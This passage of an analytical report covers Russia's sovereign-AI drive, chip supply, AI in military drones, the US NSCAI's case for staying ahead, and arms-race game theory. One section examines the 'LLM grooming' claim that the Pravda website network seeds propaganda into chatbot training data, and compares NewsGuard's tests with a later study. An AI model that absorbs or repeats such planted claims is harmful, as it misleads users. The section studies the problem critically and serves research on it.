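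It is also unclear what the figure of 11 trillion roubles measures. The law firm KKMP, in *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), calls it an "aggregate contribution", which suggests a total over several years. Spread over 2024 to 2030, it would be less than 1% of Russian output a year. If it means extra output in 2030 alone, it would be closer to 4 or 5%, which is very ambitious.

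### Sovereign AI and the link to defence

At the AI Journey conference on 19 November 2025, Putin called for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian generative models (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, Reuters). The digital ministry already had an analytical centre, but according to KKMP it lacked the authority to give other bodies orders and check the results. Putin also wanted a national plan to bring AI into every key industry by 2030, and said the security and intelligence services should use only Russian models so that their data would not leave the country.

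On 26 February 2026 Putin signed a decree creating a presidential commission on AI, whose duties include coordinating ministries, regions and the central bank (TASS). In March the government approved a plan for supercomputers and for the network that connects universities and research institutes (Interfax, 2026).

Putin met officials and technology companies in the Kremlin on 10 April 2026. According to GMT8 Press' *Putin announced the establishment of a committee to develop Russia's artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that AI, digital platforms and autonomous systems were changing the economy, education, health care, logistics, defence and security. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* presents defence as the main theme. It reports that Russian developers were to build and train their basic models without relying on foreign software libraries, and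 that ministers had to demonstrate working systems every year instead of submitting written reports. Two senior officials, Dmitry Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, would lead the AI commission.

www1.ru also describes dependence on foreign neural networks in defence as a "digital time bomb". It does not attribute the phrase to anyone at the meeting, so nobody should quote it as Putin's. His own mention of defence came in a long list of fields that AI was changing, which is thin evidence of a new weapons programme. He had made a similar link before. In the Kremlin's transcript of his December 2024 speech, President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), he said AI should strengthen the country's defence capability.

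Russia's 2019 strategy has no chapter on the armed forces, but Nocetti (2020), in a study for the French institute IFRI, found that the authorities had already handed large parts of AI development to the military and the arms industry. The civilian strategy therefore never covered everything Russia was doing. In China's 2017 plan, by contrast, the link between civilian and military work was official policy.

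In the speech on 26 November 2026 in which he revised his remark about ruling the world, Putin proposed another update to Russia's AI strategy. The existing strategy runs to 2030, but Balakirev (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* ("Putin proposed updating Russia's AI strategy, designed to run until 2036"), gives 2036 as the end date, so the new version would apparently run six years longer.

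*普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略* ("Putin: Russia needs to update its national AI strategy to 2036") (Luan, 2026) lists four demands Putin made in support of Russian models. He called for a choice of models on phones, more reliable digital data for training, wider use of AI in scientific research, and better conditions for putting the models to use, which would attract investment.

Putin also wanted rules on which actions AI agents may take only under human control. Seven humanoid robots, developed with Sber's help, danced for him and President Tokayev of Kazakhstan. A year earlier, another Russian robot had fallen over on stage, according to Digital Watch's *Kremlin launches new push for domestic AI development*.

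### Why Moscow argues from sovereignty

Sovereign AI means AI that a state can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. Russian leaders give three reasons for wanting it: foreign suppliers could cut Russia off, foreign models carry foreign values, and foreign systems could leak secrets.

Russia's fear of being cut off comes from experience. Microsoft, SAP, Oracle and many other companies suspended sales or left after the invasion of Ukraine, and their Russian customers lost updates, support and sometimes access. According to Kommersant, Putin told the 2026 conference that Russia's partners had "simply left", without saying why, and that it would be equally dangerous if outsiders secretly used a program for their own purposes. Ukraine's allies see the loss of access as a consequence of the war Russia started, and Russia could have avoided most of it by not invading.

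The fear is also more justified for AI services run by American companies, which can close a Russian customer's account overnight, than for open-weight models such as Qwen, which nobody can take back once downloaded. But open-weight models still need chips, which foreign governments can restrict, and Russian users have no control over whether a next version is released or what it will be like.

Putin's argument about values has changed little over the years. Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023) reports that he called Western models "xenophobic" and wanted AI rooted in Russia's traditional culture. In 2024 he spoke of "worldview sovereignty", arguing that the people who build a model bring their own language, history and national interests to it. In 2025 he said models could shape how entire countries think, according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign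 AI technologies*. A chatbot's training affects how it answers political questions, and democracies worry about that too. But the Russian government also has a strong interest in controlling what chatbots tell Russians about the war, because it jails people for what they say about it.

Russia's pursuit of AI sovereignty is also a commercial policy. Putin said the national plan for adopting AI would "create an entire market", according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. If ministries and state companies must buy Russian models, Sber and Yandex get customers they might lose in open competition. Sber also organises the conference where Putin makes these speeches.

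Russia still talks about leadership in AI. In 2024 Putin said the country "must become a world leader" both in creating AI and in using it, and called for equal participation in the global race for strong AI. The shift towards independence is mainly one of emphasis. It makes sense for a country that is behind, because a claim of some progress towards independence is harder to disprove than a claim to first place.

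### Computing power and chips

Under the strategy, Russia aims to raise the country's total supercomputing power from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second, by 2030. That would take about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the low precision that AI developers normally use, or about 15,000 at the high precision that physicists need. Either number is less than 0.1% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that the Stanford survey counted worldwide.

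Yandex built three of Russia's most powerful supercomputers in 2021, with 3,776 Nvidia A100 chips between them. An A100 has roughly a third of the computing power of an H100, so the three together are equivalent to about 1,200 H100s.

Sanctions have made chips slower and more expensive for Russia to get, but they haven't stopped the trade. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August. Each can hold up to eight AI chips. If every server was full, Russia received nearly 9,000 chips by this route in five months, more than twice as many as Yandex's three machines contain. Russia may therefore have much more computing power than its companies have announced, though still very little by American or Chinese standards.

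Russia thinks electricity is one of the few resources for AI that it has in abundance. Putin told the 2025 conference that Russia planned to build 38 nuclear power units in less than two decades, with almost as much capacity as all its existing units, as well as small reactors close to data centres. Russia could end up with too few chips to use its power, whereas American developers often have chips they can't yet power.

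### Money, people and models

The Russian government planned to spend just over 5 billion roubles (about $55 million) supporting AI in 2024, according to Interfax. The four American companies that planned to invest $650 billion in 2026 would spend that much in about 45 minutes. Sber invests much more than the government, but no Russian company comes close to the American sums. Borrowing in Russia was also very expensive, since the central bank kept its main interest rate at 21% for the first half of 2025.

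Many of the people that the 2019 strategy relied on have left. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the IT workforce, had gone abroad and not returned. Most still worked for Russian companies then, so the immediate loss was smaller than 100,000. But specialists who have settled in Belgrade or Yerevan can easily switch to foreign employers. CGTN (2024), a Chinese state broadcaster with no reason to embarrass Moscow, reported that software development had suffered Russia's biggest brain drain.

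Russia has lost AI engineers and the business they bring, including some from Yandex. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024 and kept a team of engineers who had left Russia. The team became Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out computing power for AI. In September 2025 Nebius signed a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion, more than 300 times what the Russian government had set aside for AI the year before.

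The Russian state is trying to train replacement AI specialists. *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem*, an article from June 2026, describes a new AI faculty at Moscow State University with places for 72 students, more than half of them tuition-free. The oligarch Oleg Deripaska helps fund it, and its students can use one of the country's most powerful supercomputers. The faculty is a good size for an elite course, but small compared with the national strategy's target of 15,500 AI graduates a year.

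Despite these limited means, Sber and Yandex have built working language models. In November 2025 Sber published the weights of a GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek's R1. That was an achievement for a company under sanctions, but size alone is a weak indicator of quality.

Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sber executive, said in December 2024 that Russia was six to nine months behind both the United States and China, according to *Russia will boost global AI clout* (2024), Awesome Capital's copy of a Reuters interview. If Epoch AI is right that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, his estimate would put Russia about level with China. The same article says Russia ranked 31st of 83 countries in the Global AI Index, behind India and Brazil. The index covers investment and adoption as well as models, so the ranking doesn't strictly contradict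 Vedyakhin. But the popularity of Chinese models on Yandex's cloud counts against his estimate.

Some Russian AI models are built on Chinese ones. In December 2024 Putin praised T-Bank, among others, for great progress in developing neural models. T-Bank built its T-Pro models by further training Alibaba's Qwen. This is a sensible way to save money, but it doesn't meet Putin's demand a year later that Russian specialists train and fully control such models "at all stages".

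### What AI does in a drone

Russia's shortage of computing power hardly affects the AI in its drones. A network that recognises vehicles may have tens of millions of parameters, about one ten-thousandth as many as Sber's large model. An engineer can train one on a single good graphics card, and a computer the size of a bank card can run it in flight. The most valuable training data is footage from real battles. Ukraine had collected two million hours of drone footage by the end of 2024. Russia has published no figure, but it has flown enough drones to have a great deal of footage too.

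AI helps most against jamming, the radio noise that both armies broadcast and that is usually strongest near the target. With automatic lock-on, the drone pilot chooses a target on the video screen, and software follows its shape from frame to frame over the last few hundred metres. Recognition software can also suggest a target or, in principle, choose one without a pilot.

Long-range drones normally navigate by satellite signals, which Ukraine also jams. A drone can estimate its position from its speed and direction, but small errors add up. At 180 kilometres an hour, an error of 2% puts it 3.6 kilometres off course after an hour. The drone can correct this by comparing camera images of the ground with stored pictures. American cruise missiles used a simple form of this method in the 1980s, and modern image recognition makes it cheaper and less affected by snow, shadows or damaged buildings.

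Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful strikes by Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that a unit needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Russian drones with equally good software should improve about as much, but nobody has published comparable figures for them.

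Russia also has ways to resist jamming that don't need AI. It has made heavy use of small drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Jamming can't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until the end of the flight. Many of Russia's long-range drones carry special antennas that filter out false satellite signals. A Russian drone that gets through Ukrainian jamming may therefore not be using AI.

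### What investigators found in the wreckage

Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, which takes apart captured and crashed drones and publishes photographs of the parts. Ukraine wants its allies to tighten sanctions, so it has an interest in publicising foreign components. But photographs of circuit boards are much better evidence than statements by either side, and the same family of American computers has turned up in several types of drone.

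| Drone | Found in the wreckage | Claimed, but not proved by the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet, a short-range attack drone | Nvidia Jetson TX2 computer | Recognises and classifies targets itself |
| V2U, a newer attack drone that HUR described in 2025 | Nvidia Jetson Orin computer on a Chinese circuit board, camera | Searches for and selects targets without a pilot; flies in coordinated groups |
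| A version of the long-range Shahed, described in 2025 | Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, infrared camera | Finds targets on its own in flight |

Jetson computers are made for running neural networks on live video, and a drone that only followed satellite coordinates would have little need for one. So some Russian drones almost certainly process images on board. The parts alone don't show how well the software works or how autonomous it is. To find out, investigators would need to recover and test the software, or observe many attacks in which no pilot could have been involved.

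Some of the Russian Shahed drones that Ukraine has recovered also carry cameras and radio modems, so an operator far away can steer them by video. If one hits a moving train, either a person or a program may have aimed it. Russian manufacturers' advertising isn't reliable evidence of which, because they may exaggerate to sell drones.

The claims about swarms are weaker still. Digital Watch reported in November 2025 that Ukraine was warning of Russian AI drones that could attack in coordinated swarms up to 62 miles away. Drones in a true swarm share information and divide the targets among themselves, but from the ground they would look much the same as several drones flying the same route together.

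The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in its Military Strategy* argues that rapid work on AI has given Russia an advantage over Western weapons. The same article reports that Helsing, a German company, was to deliver 6,000 drones to Ukraine that could find and attack targets without a signal or a data connection. That makes a lasting Russian advantage hard to believe, as does the fact that the two armies copy each other quickly and can buy much the same electronics.

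### Foreign parts, and why the neighbours worry

Nvidia's Jetson computers are ordinary commercial products that engineers and students use in robots and smart cameras. In December 2024 Nvidia cut the price of its cheapest Jetson Orin kit to $249. The company stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, but thousands of shops and distributors elsewhere stock these computers, and a buyer in a third country can ship them to Russia.

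Putin wants Russia to control every stage of AI, but the best-documented AI in its armed forces runs on American computers. Russia's drones also contain other foreign parts. In January 2023, CNN reported on a Ukrainian study of an Iranian-made Shahed, in which 40 of the 52 components examined appeared to come from 13 American companies. In July 2025, Reuters reported that a Russian arms maker was receiving Chinese engines for a similar drone in shipments labelled as cooling equipment.

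Russia's neighbours have reason to worry even though its chatbots are mediocre. Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in July 2025 alone. Jamming is the cheapest defence against them because one transmitter can affect many drones. If more drones can steer by camera, defenders have to shoot more of them down, sometimes with missiles that cost many times as much as the drone. In September 2025 around 20 Russian drones entered Poland, where NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Many were cheap decoys, and there is no good evidence that AI guided them. But the incursion showed that Russian drones could reach NATO territory, and European governments have since made their own plans to defend against them.

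Drones under human control also endanger civilians. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to crimes against humanity. The pilots watched by video and could see whom they were hitting. More autonomy would add the risk that software mistakes a family's van for a military vehicle, and would make it harder to establish who was responsible.

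### Did Russia "groom" Western chatbots?

Russia's neighbours also worry about propaganda. The best-known claim about AI and Russian propaganda concerns the Pravda network, a group of around 150 websites that the French government agency VIGINUM first exposed in February 2024. The sites automatically copy stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media accounts into dozens of languages. Few people read them. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a Washington research group, suggested that the sites might be aimed at AI models instead, a practice it called "LLM grooming". If millions of these articles end up in a model's training data, the model may absorb Russian claims as facts.

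NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this in March 2025. It took 15 false stories that the network had spread and asked ten leading chatbots about each in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, about 34% repeated the false story, 48% debunked it and 18% avoided the question. Fifty-six answers linked directly to the network's articles. News outlets around the world reported that Russian propaganda had "infected" Western AI.

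Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and two colleagues reached a different conclusion in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. They collected 416 answers from four chatbots, asking the questions in Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% mentioned the Pravda sites, often to warn that the claim was unreliable. The chatbots mentioned the sites mostly in reply to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories.

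The researchers attributed these references to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about an invented scandal at a military base in a small town. The chatbot searches the web and finds only the Pravda pages, because the story was too obscure for any serious newspaper to deny. It then cites those pages, even if no one has corrupted its training.

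The two studies differ more on repetition than on links. NewsGuard's 56 links amount to about 12% of its answers, close to the 8% in the later study. The questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's questions either assumed the false story was true or asked for help spreading it, so its 34% is a fair measure of how chatbots behave under pressure but a poor estimate of what an ordinary user will see. The later study was small, covered four chatbots instead of ten, and could not examine the models' training data, so it doesn't rule out grooming.

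There is some evidence that people wanted to groom the models. John Mark Dougan, an American who moved to Moscow and spreads Russian propaganda, told an audience there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Neither study shows that this has worked through training. The explanation matters because a developer who suspects grooming would filter the training text, while data voids call for better search results and a clear warning when the only sources are poor. Small languages such as Latvian or Estonian probably have more of these gaps than English because fewer journalists write in them.

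## The US National Security Commission on AI and the argument for staying ahead

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body of technology executives, scientists and former officials, made the fullest official argument for keeping the United States ahead in AI. Congress created it in August 2018, a year after China released its AI plan. The commissioners approved their final report on 1 March 2021. According to the trade publication Inside Defense, they framed most of its findings around competition with China. American politicians of both parties have since repeated the argument, usually without the commission's qualifications.

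### The commissioners

Elise Stefanik, a Republican member of the House, was the key lawmaker behind the commission, according to the American Institute of Physics. Members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. In his *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* (2018), President Trump welcomed the commission but objected that a body appointed mostly by legislators could not belong to the executive branch. He said he would treat it as independent.

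Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chairman. The other members included Safra Catz, head of the software company Oracle, Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Scientists and research managers also served, such as Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET.

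### What they told Congress

NSCAI's *Final Report* starts from the belief that machines able to perceive, decide and act faster than people will give an advantage in any field, civilian or military. Its other starting point is that America's technological predominance is under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could become the world's leader in AI within a decade if trends do not change. The report accuses Russia of cyberattacks and disinformation but does not describe it as a country that might take the lead.

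The commissioners' language was sometimes grander than their analysis. For example, they wrote that AI was "not even comparable" to a general-purpose technology like electricity, but then used a Thomas Edison remark about electricity to explain AI.

In much of the report, the commissioners criticized the American government as unprepared to use AI or defend against it. They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025. They also proposed a White House technology council led by the vice president, an academy to train digital specialists for government, and easier immigration for AI experts. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, pointed out that a single plant 110 miles from China made the vast majority of the most advanced chips.

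The commissioners asked Congress to double non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies a starting point of $2 billion in 2022. The Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for that year, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Four American companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, about twenty times the commissioners' target. Congress was more generous with chips. Schmidt and Work had suggested spending perhaps $35 billion on chip factories, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the chip industry.

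Some of the commissioners' advice was cautious. They wanted better testing of military AI, talks with rivals about how AI might affect a crisis, and a public American commitment that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, with similar promises from Russia and China. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in America's interest. They also opposed a complete break with China. The South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* reported that they thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or all technology trade.

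### Who stood to gain

Google, Oracle and Amazon regularly compete for defence contracts, and Winters argued that they stood to profit from the commission's recommendations. One was a national research infrastructure that would include cloud computing, which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell.

The commission was also slow to open its work to the public. EPIC requested its records and sued after a year without success, and a judge ordered the commission to open its meetings and files. In the preface to its final report, NSCAI listed five public sessions and more than 2,500 pages of released material as signs of its commitment to transparency, but did not mention the court order.

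Schmidt drew the most criticism. In an October 2022 investigation republished by Newsio (2022), CNBC found that he and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rules, and noted that Congress had meant the commission to consist of people from the industry. Schmidt said he had followed the rules and disclosed his investments to the government, but Fudzilla (2022) pointed out that neither the public nor journalists could see the filing. *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022) put the AI investments of Schmidt and his partners at more than $2 billion.

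Not all of Schmidt's investments gave him a reason to take a harder line on Beijing. While he was warning Washington about Chinese AI, his foundation put $17 million into a fund with ties to the Chinese AI industry, according to the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group.

Several members had a financial interest in more public spending on AI, and few had any in strict rules for it. That doesn't make the commission's argument wrong, but a commission with more civil liberties lawyers and labour economists might have given the same advice on chips and quite different advice on regulation. Winters complained that the commissioners praised privacy and accountability without proposing specific protections for individuals. After the commission closed, Schmidt, Work and the commission's executive director founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with money from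 a Schmidt fund.

### The argument as a chain

The commissioners never set out their case as a formal argument, but it depends on five premises:

- AI will decide which countries are economically and militarily powerful.
- A country that takes an early lead in AI will keep it.
- America's rivals intend to take the lead.
- Advances in civilian AI turn into military advantages.
- The world would be worse off if an authoritarian state led in AI.

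Therefore, the commissioners concluded, the United States must stay ahead.

### Does AI decide which countries are powerful?

The history of industrialisation suggests that a lead in AI might shift the balance of power between countries. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, notes that in 1790 Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900 Europe produced 62% and China 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. Scharre, an expert on military technology at CNAS, expects AI's civilian uses to matter more than its weapons in the long run, because productivity gains compound. An economy that grows by an extra 1% a year is about 35% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise be.

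But the country that invents a technology may not be the one that benefits most from it. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who opened a 2018 article with Putin's remark, gives the aircraft carrier as an example. The British navy invented it in 1918 but at first wanted the aircraft mainly as spotters for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. AI will probably matter a great deal to national power, but "decide" is too strong, since much depends on how armies and companies reorganise to use it. Industrialisation also took about a century to produce Scharre's figures, longer than any government plans for.

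### Does an early lead last?

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that how long a country keeps a military advantage from a new technology depends on how fast the technology spreads. Stealth aircraft are expensive, complicated and useless to civilians, so few countries have managed to copy them. Railways also gave nineteenth-century armies a large advantage, but merchants wanted them too, so companies built dense networks in many countries and no army kept its advantage for long.

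AI resembles both. If commercial companies kept driving AI development, Horowitz expected the technology to spread quickly and the advantage of being first to shrink. If the most important military uses came from secret defence research, or if computing costs excluded all but the richest countries, he expected the leaders to keep more of their advantage. He did not claim to know which would happen.

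The evidence since 2018 is mixed. Very few companies can now afford to train a frontier model, which favours the leaders. But Chinese developers have trailed by an average of only seven months since 2023, and many of them publish their models' weights. The American lead in compute has lasted much better than the lead in models.

Jeffrey Ding thinks the commission judged China by the wrong measures. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that the commission had relied on China's share of breakthrough papers and its investment in start-ups, which measure how well a country invents things. He argued that long-term growth depends more on diffusion, meaning how widely a country's ordinary companies adopt inventions. He cited an estimate that 93% of productivity gains in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad.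 He said analysts who looked only at inventions had also overrated the Soviet Union after the Second World War.

Ding tested the idea by sorting the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations ranking of countries, into two groups. On the indicators of invention, China's average rank was 13.8, close to America's 11.9. On the indicators of diffusion, China's average rank was 47.2 and America's was 26.9.

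In his testimony, Ding repeated a judgement, from an article he had written with two colleagues, that Chinese language models were years behind their competitors. Since then the gap has been months. His main argument doesn't depend on that judgement, though, because a country can have excellent models and still use them poorly.

Ding also limited his claim to economic growth, and accepted that inventing first may matter more for military power, prestige and control of supply chains. If he is right about growth, American politicians who want to stay ahead should worry less about the newest model and more about their country's 21st place in Microsoft's ranking of AI use. Ding recommended community colleges and centres that help small businesses adopt new technology.

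### Rivals' intentions and dual use

The commissioners are partly right about what America's rivals intend. China did set out to lead in AI by 2030, while Russia mostly wants to avoid depending on others. But wanting to lead an industry is different from wanting to use superintelligence to dominate other countries permanently. In American speeches, evidence of the first aim is often treated as evidence of the second.

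The claim that civilian AI has military uses is easier to defend, and image recognition is one example. But Horowitz notes that some military uses need more than civilian technology. A military drone swarm may have to adapt when an enemy shoots down a third of it, which a swarm of delivery drones does not have to do.

Armed forces can also reject technology that works. The X-47B was an experimental American drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The US military did not fund its further development, which Horowitz blames on bureaucratic resistance. He adds that fighter pilots dominate the US Air Force, which has hesitated to invest in drones.

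The premise that civilian AI converts easily to military use also conflicts with the claim that an early lead lasts, because a rival could build weapons from models that anyone can download. If conversion is difficult, a military lead may last, but a lead in chatbots is weak evidence of who has it. Anyone who holds both premises has to explain what stops a rival from copying, and the usual answer is compute, which is expensive and hard to hide.

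### Would an authoritarian lead be worse?

Schmidt and Work called the competition in AI "also a values competition" and China's use of AI at home a "chilling precedent". China's surveillance in Xinjiang is strong evidence for their view. American developers agree with them on the principle. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

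Most people in democracies would probably accept this premise. But it covers only two outcomes, leaving out others, such as a world in which several countries have similar abilities and none can dictate to the rest. An American lead also does not guarantee democratic use. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in 2026 partly because the company would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. And if developers lose control of a very powerful system, it matters little which country they live in.

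The premises therefore support only a weak version of the conclusion that America must stay ahead. They are reasons to invest in AI, protect the supply of chips, and help companies and government agencies use the technology, but they don't establish how large a lead is enough or how much risk is worth taking to keep it.

### Why "arms race" is the wrong term

Scharre accepts that countries are competing over military AI but denies that they are in an arms race. He uses a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that an arms race requires abnormally fast growth in two or more countries' military spending, driven by their rivalry. Military budgets historically grew by 4 or 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 or 25%, as they did when Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before the First World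 War.

Military spending on AI was far too small in 2021 to have such an effect. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1% and called the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed forces whose habits and organisation let them use the technology. Total spending on AI has risen sharply since 2021, and the four companies' planned spending for 2026 is close to the Pentagon's entire budget for 2020. But most of that money goes into commercial products, so it doesn't fit the definition either.

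Scharre still thinks the competition is dangerous, and describes it as a security dilemma. One danger is speed. Before he joined the commission, Work asked what the United States should do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster than people, even if the machines decided badly. If an army responds by automating its own decisions, its rival has a reason to automate more, until neither side's commanders can keep up. Automated trading has caused similar trouble in financial markets, where prices have collapsed within minutes, but regulators can pause trading and no one has comparable authority over two armies.

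The other danger is that armed forces will skip tests. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. A funding deadline put the programme under pressure to keep to its schedule, and it carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous kind of airflow, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Fear of a foreign rival could easily lead armed forces to skip tests in the same way.

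These distinctions have had little influence on officials. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame.

### A game with two states

A simple game shows when racing makes sense. Two states each choose either to hold back, meaning to develop AI carefully, or to race. The table gives one state's results in invented numbers, where higher is better. The other state faces the same choices.

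| This state's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If both hold back, each gets 3, because both have time to test their systems and neither fears the other. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily, cut corners and end up roughly level. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 4, because a lead lasts and brings great power. A state then does better by racing whatever its rival does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a state gains by racing even when it is certain its rival will hold back.

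Now suppose that racing alone pays only 2, because the rival soon catches up and the hurried system is less safe. A state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since 3 is more than 2. A state that expects its rival to race should race. The choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival will hold back:

- Holding back pays 3*p* on average.
- Racing pays 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*.
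- Holding back is better if 3*p* is more than 1 + *p*, so if *p* is more than 50%.

The higher the payoff from racing alone, the more a state must trust its rival before it holds back. At a payoff of 2.5, it must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will also hold back. At 3, it has no reason to prefer holding back even if it is certain its rival will. So the disagreement about whether an early lead lasts is also a disagreement about which game the two states are playing. A country can expect a payoff near 4 from developing something like stealth aircraft, but nearer 2 from something like railways.

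Mistaken beliefs about a rival can produce a race that neither side wants. Suppose that racing alone would be worth 2 to each state, but Washington thinks it is worth 4 to Beijing. Washington then expects Beijing to race, so it races too, because it would get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Beijing sees this and also races. Each gets 1, and the other's behavior seems to confirm what each believed about it.

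Washington may race even if it only partly suspects that Beijing is determined to. If it sees a 40% chance that Beijing will race no matter what, it will hold back only if it is more than 83% sure that an open-minded Beijing would hold back too. If it puts that chance above 50%, it will race even if it is certain that an open-minded Beijing would hold back.

Fear of the technology itself changes the game in the other direction, toward restraint. Suppose that when both states race, someone is likely to lose control of a powerful system, so the payoff for each falls from 1 to −1. If the payoff for racing alone is 2, each state should now hold back, whatever it expects the other to do. Governments frightened enough of an accident might therefore slow down without trusting each other. Someone who thought Chinese domination just as bad as an accident would reject these payoffs, in which falling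 behind is the lesser evil.

The game leaves out a lot. Real governments choose repeatedly and can respond if the other side speeds up, which makes holding back less risky. But they can't always see what the other side is doing, and in the United States private companies make most of the decisions about how fast to develop AI.

### How talk of a race can cause one

If beliefs about a rival can start a race, then describing a race may help cause one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, has made this argument for years. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 paper he wrote with Stephen Cave on the dangers of the race narrative, which exist even if there is no real race. One danger is that developers come to treat ethical concerns as obstacles.

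His recent criticism is sharper. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his view that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the AGI race that does exist is mostly between American companies, and that many who promote the story stand to gain from it through investment or lighter regulation.

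There is good evidence that companies use the story this way. According to The Wire China, American AI companies have cited the race when asking for more energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted material. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, found this argument in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation.

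Politicians have adopted the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". Lawfare, a legal affairs website, says the idea of a race with China is central to the Trump administration's turn against AI regulation, which began when Trump cancelled Biden's basic safety reporting rules for AI companies. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that claims American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water".

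Ó hÉigeartaigh is largely right about superintelligence, for which Beijing has set no date or target. But his point would be too strong if applied to AI competition in general, because Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that AI would help China win the initiative in a global technological contest. Some people outside industry also think the race is real. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

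The claim that China is racing can also become self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if that belief spreads. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that Chinese leaders can read American AI companies' claims too. If they came to believe that countries left behind in AI would be permanently subjugated, it would be logical for them to try to catch up or to stop AI development altogether.

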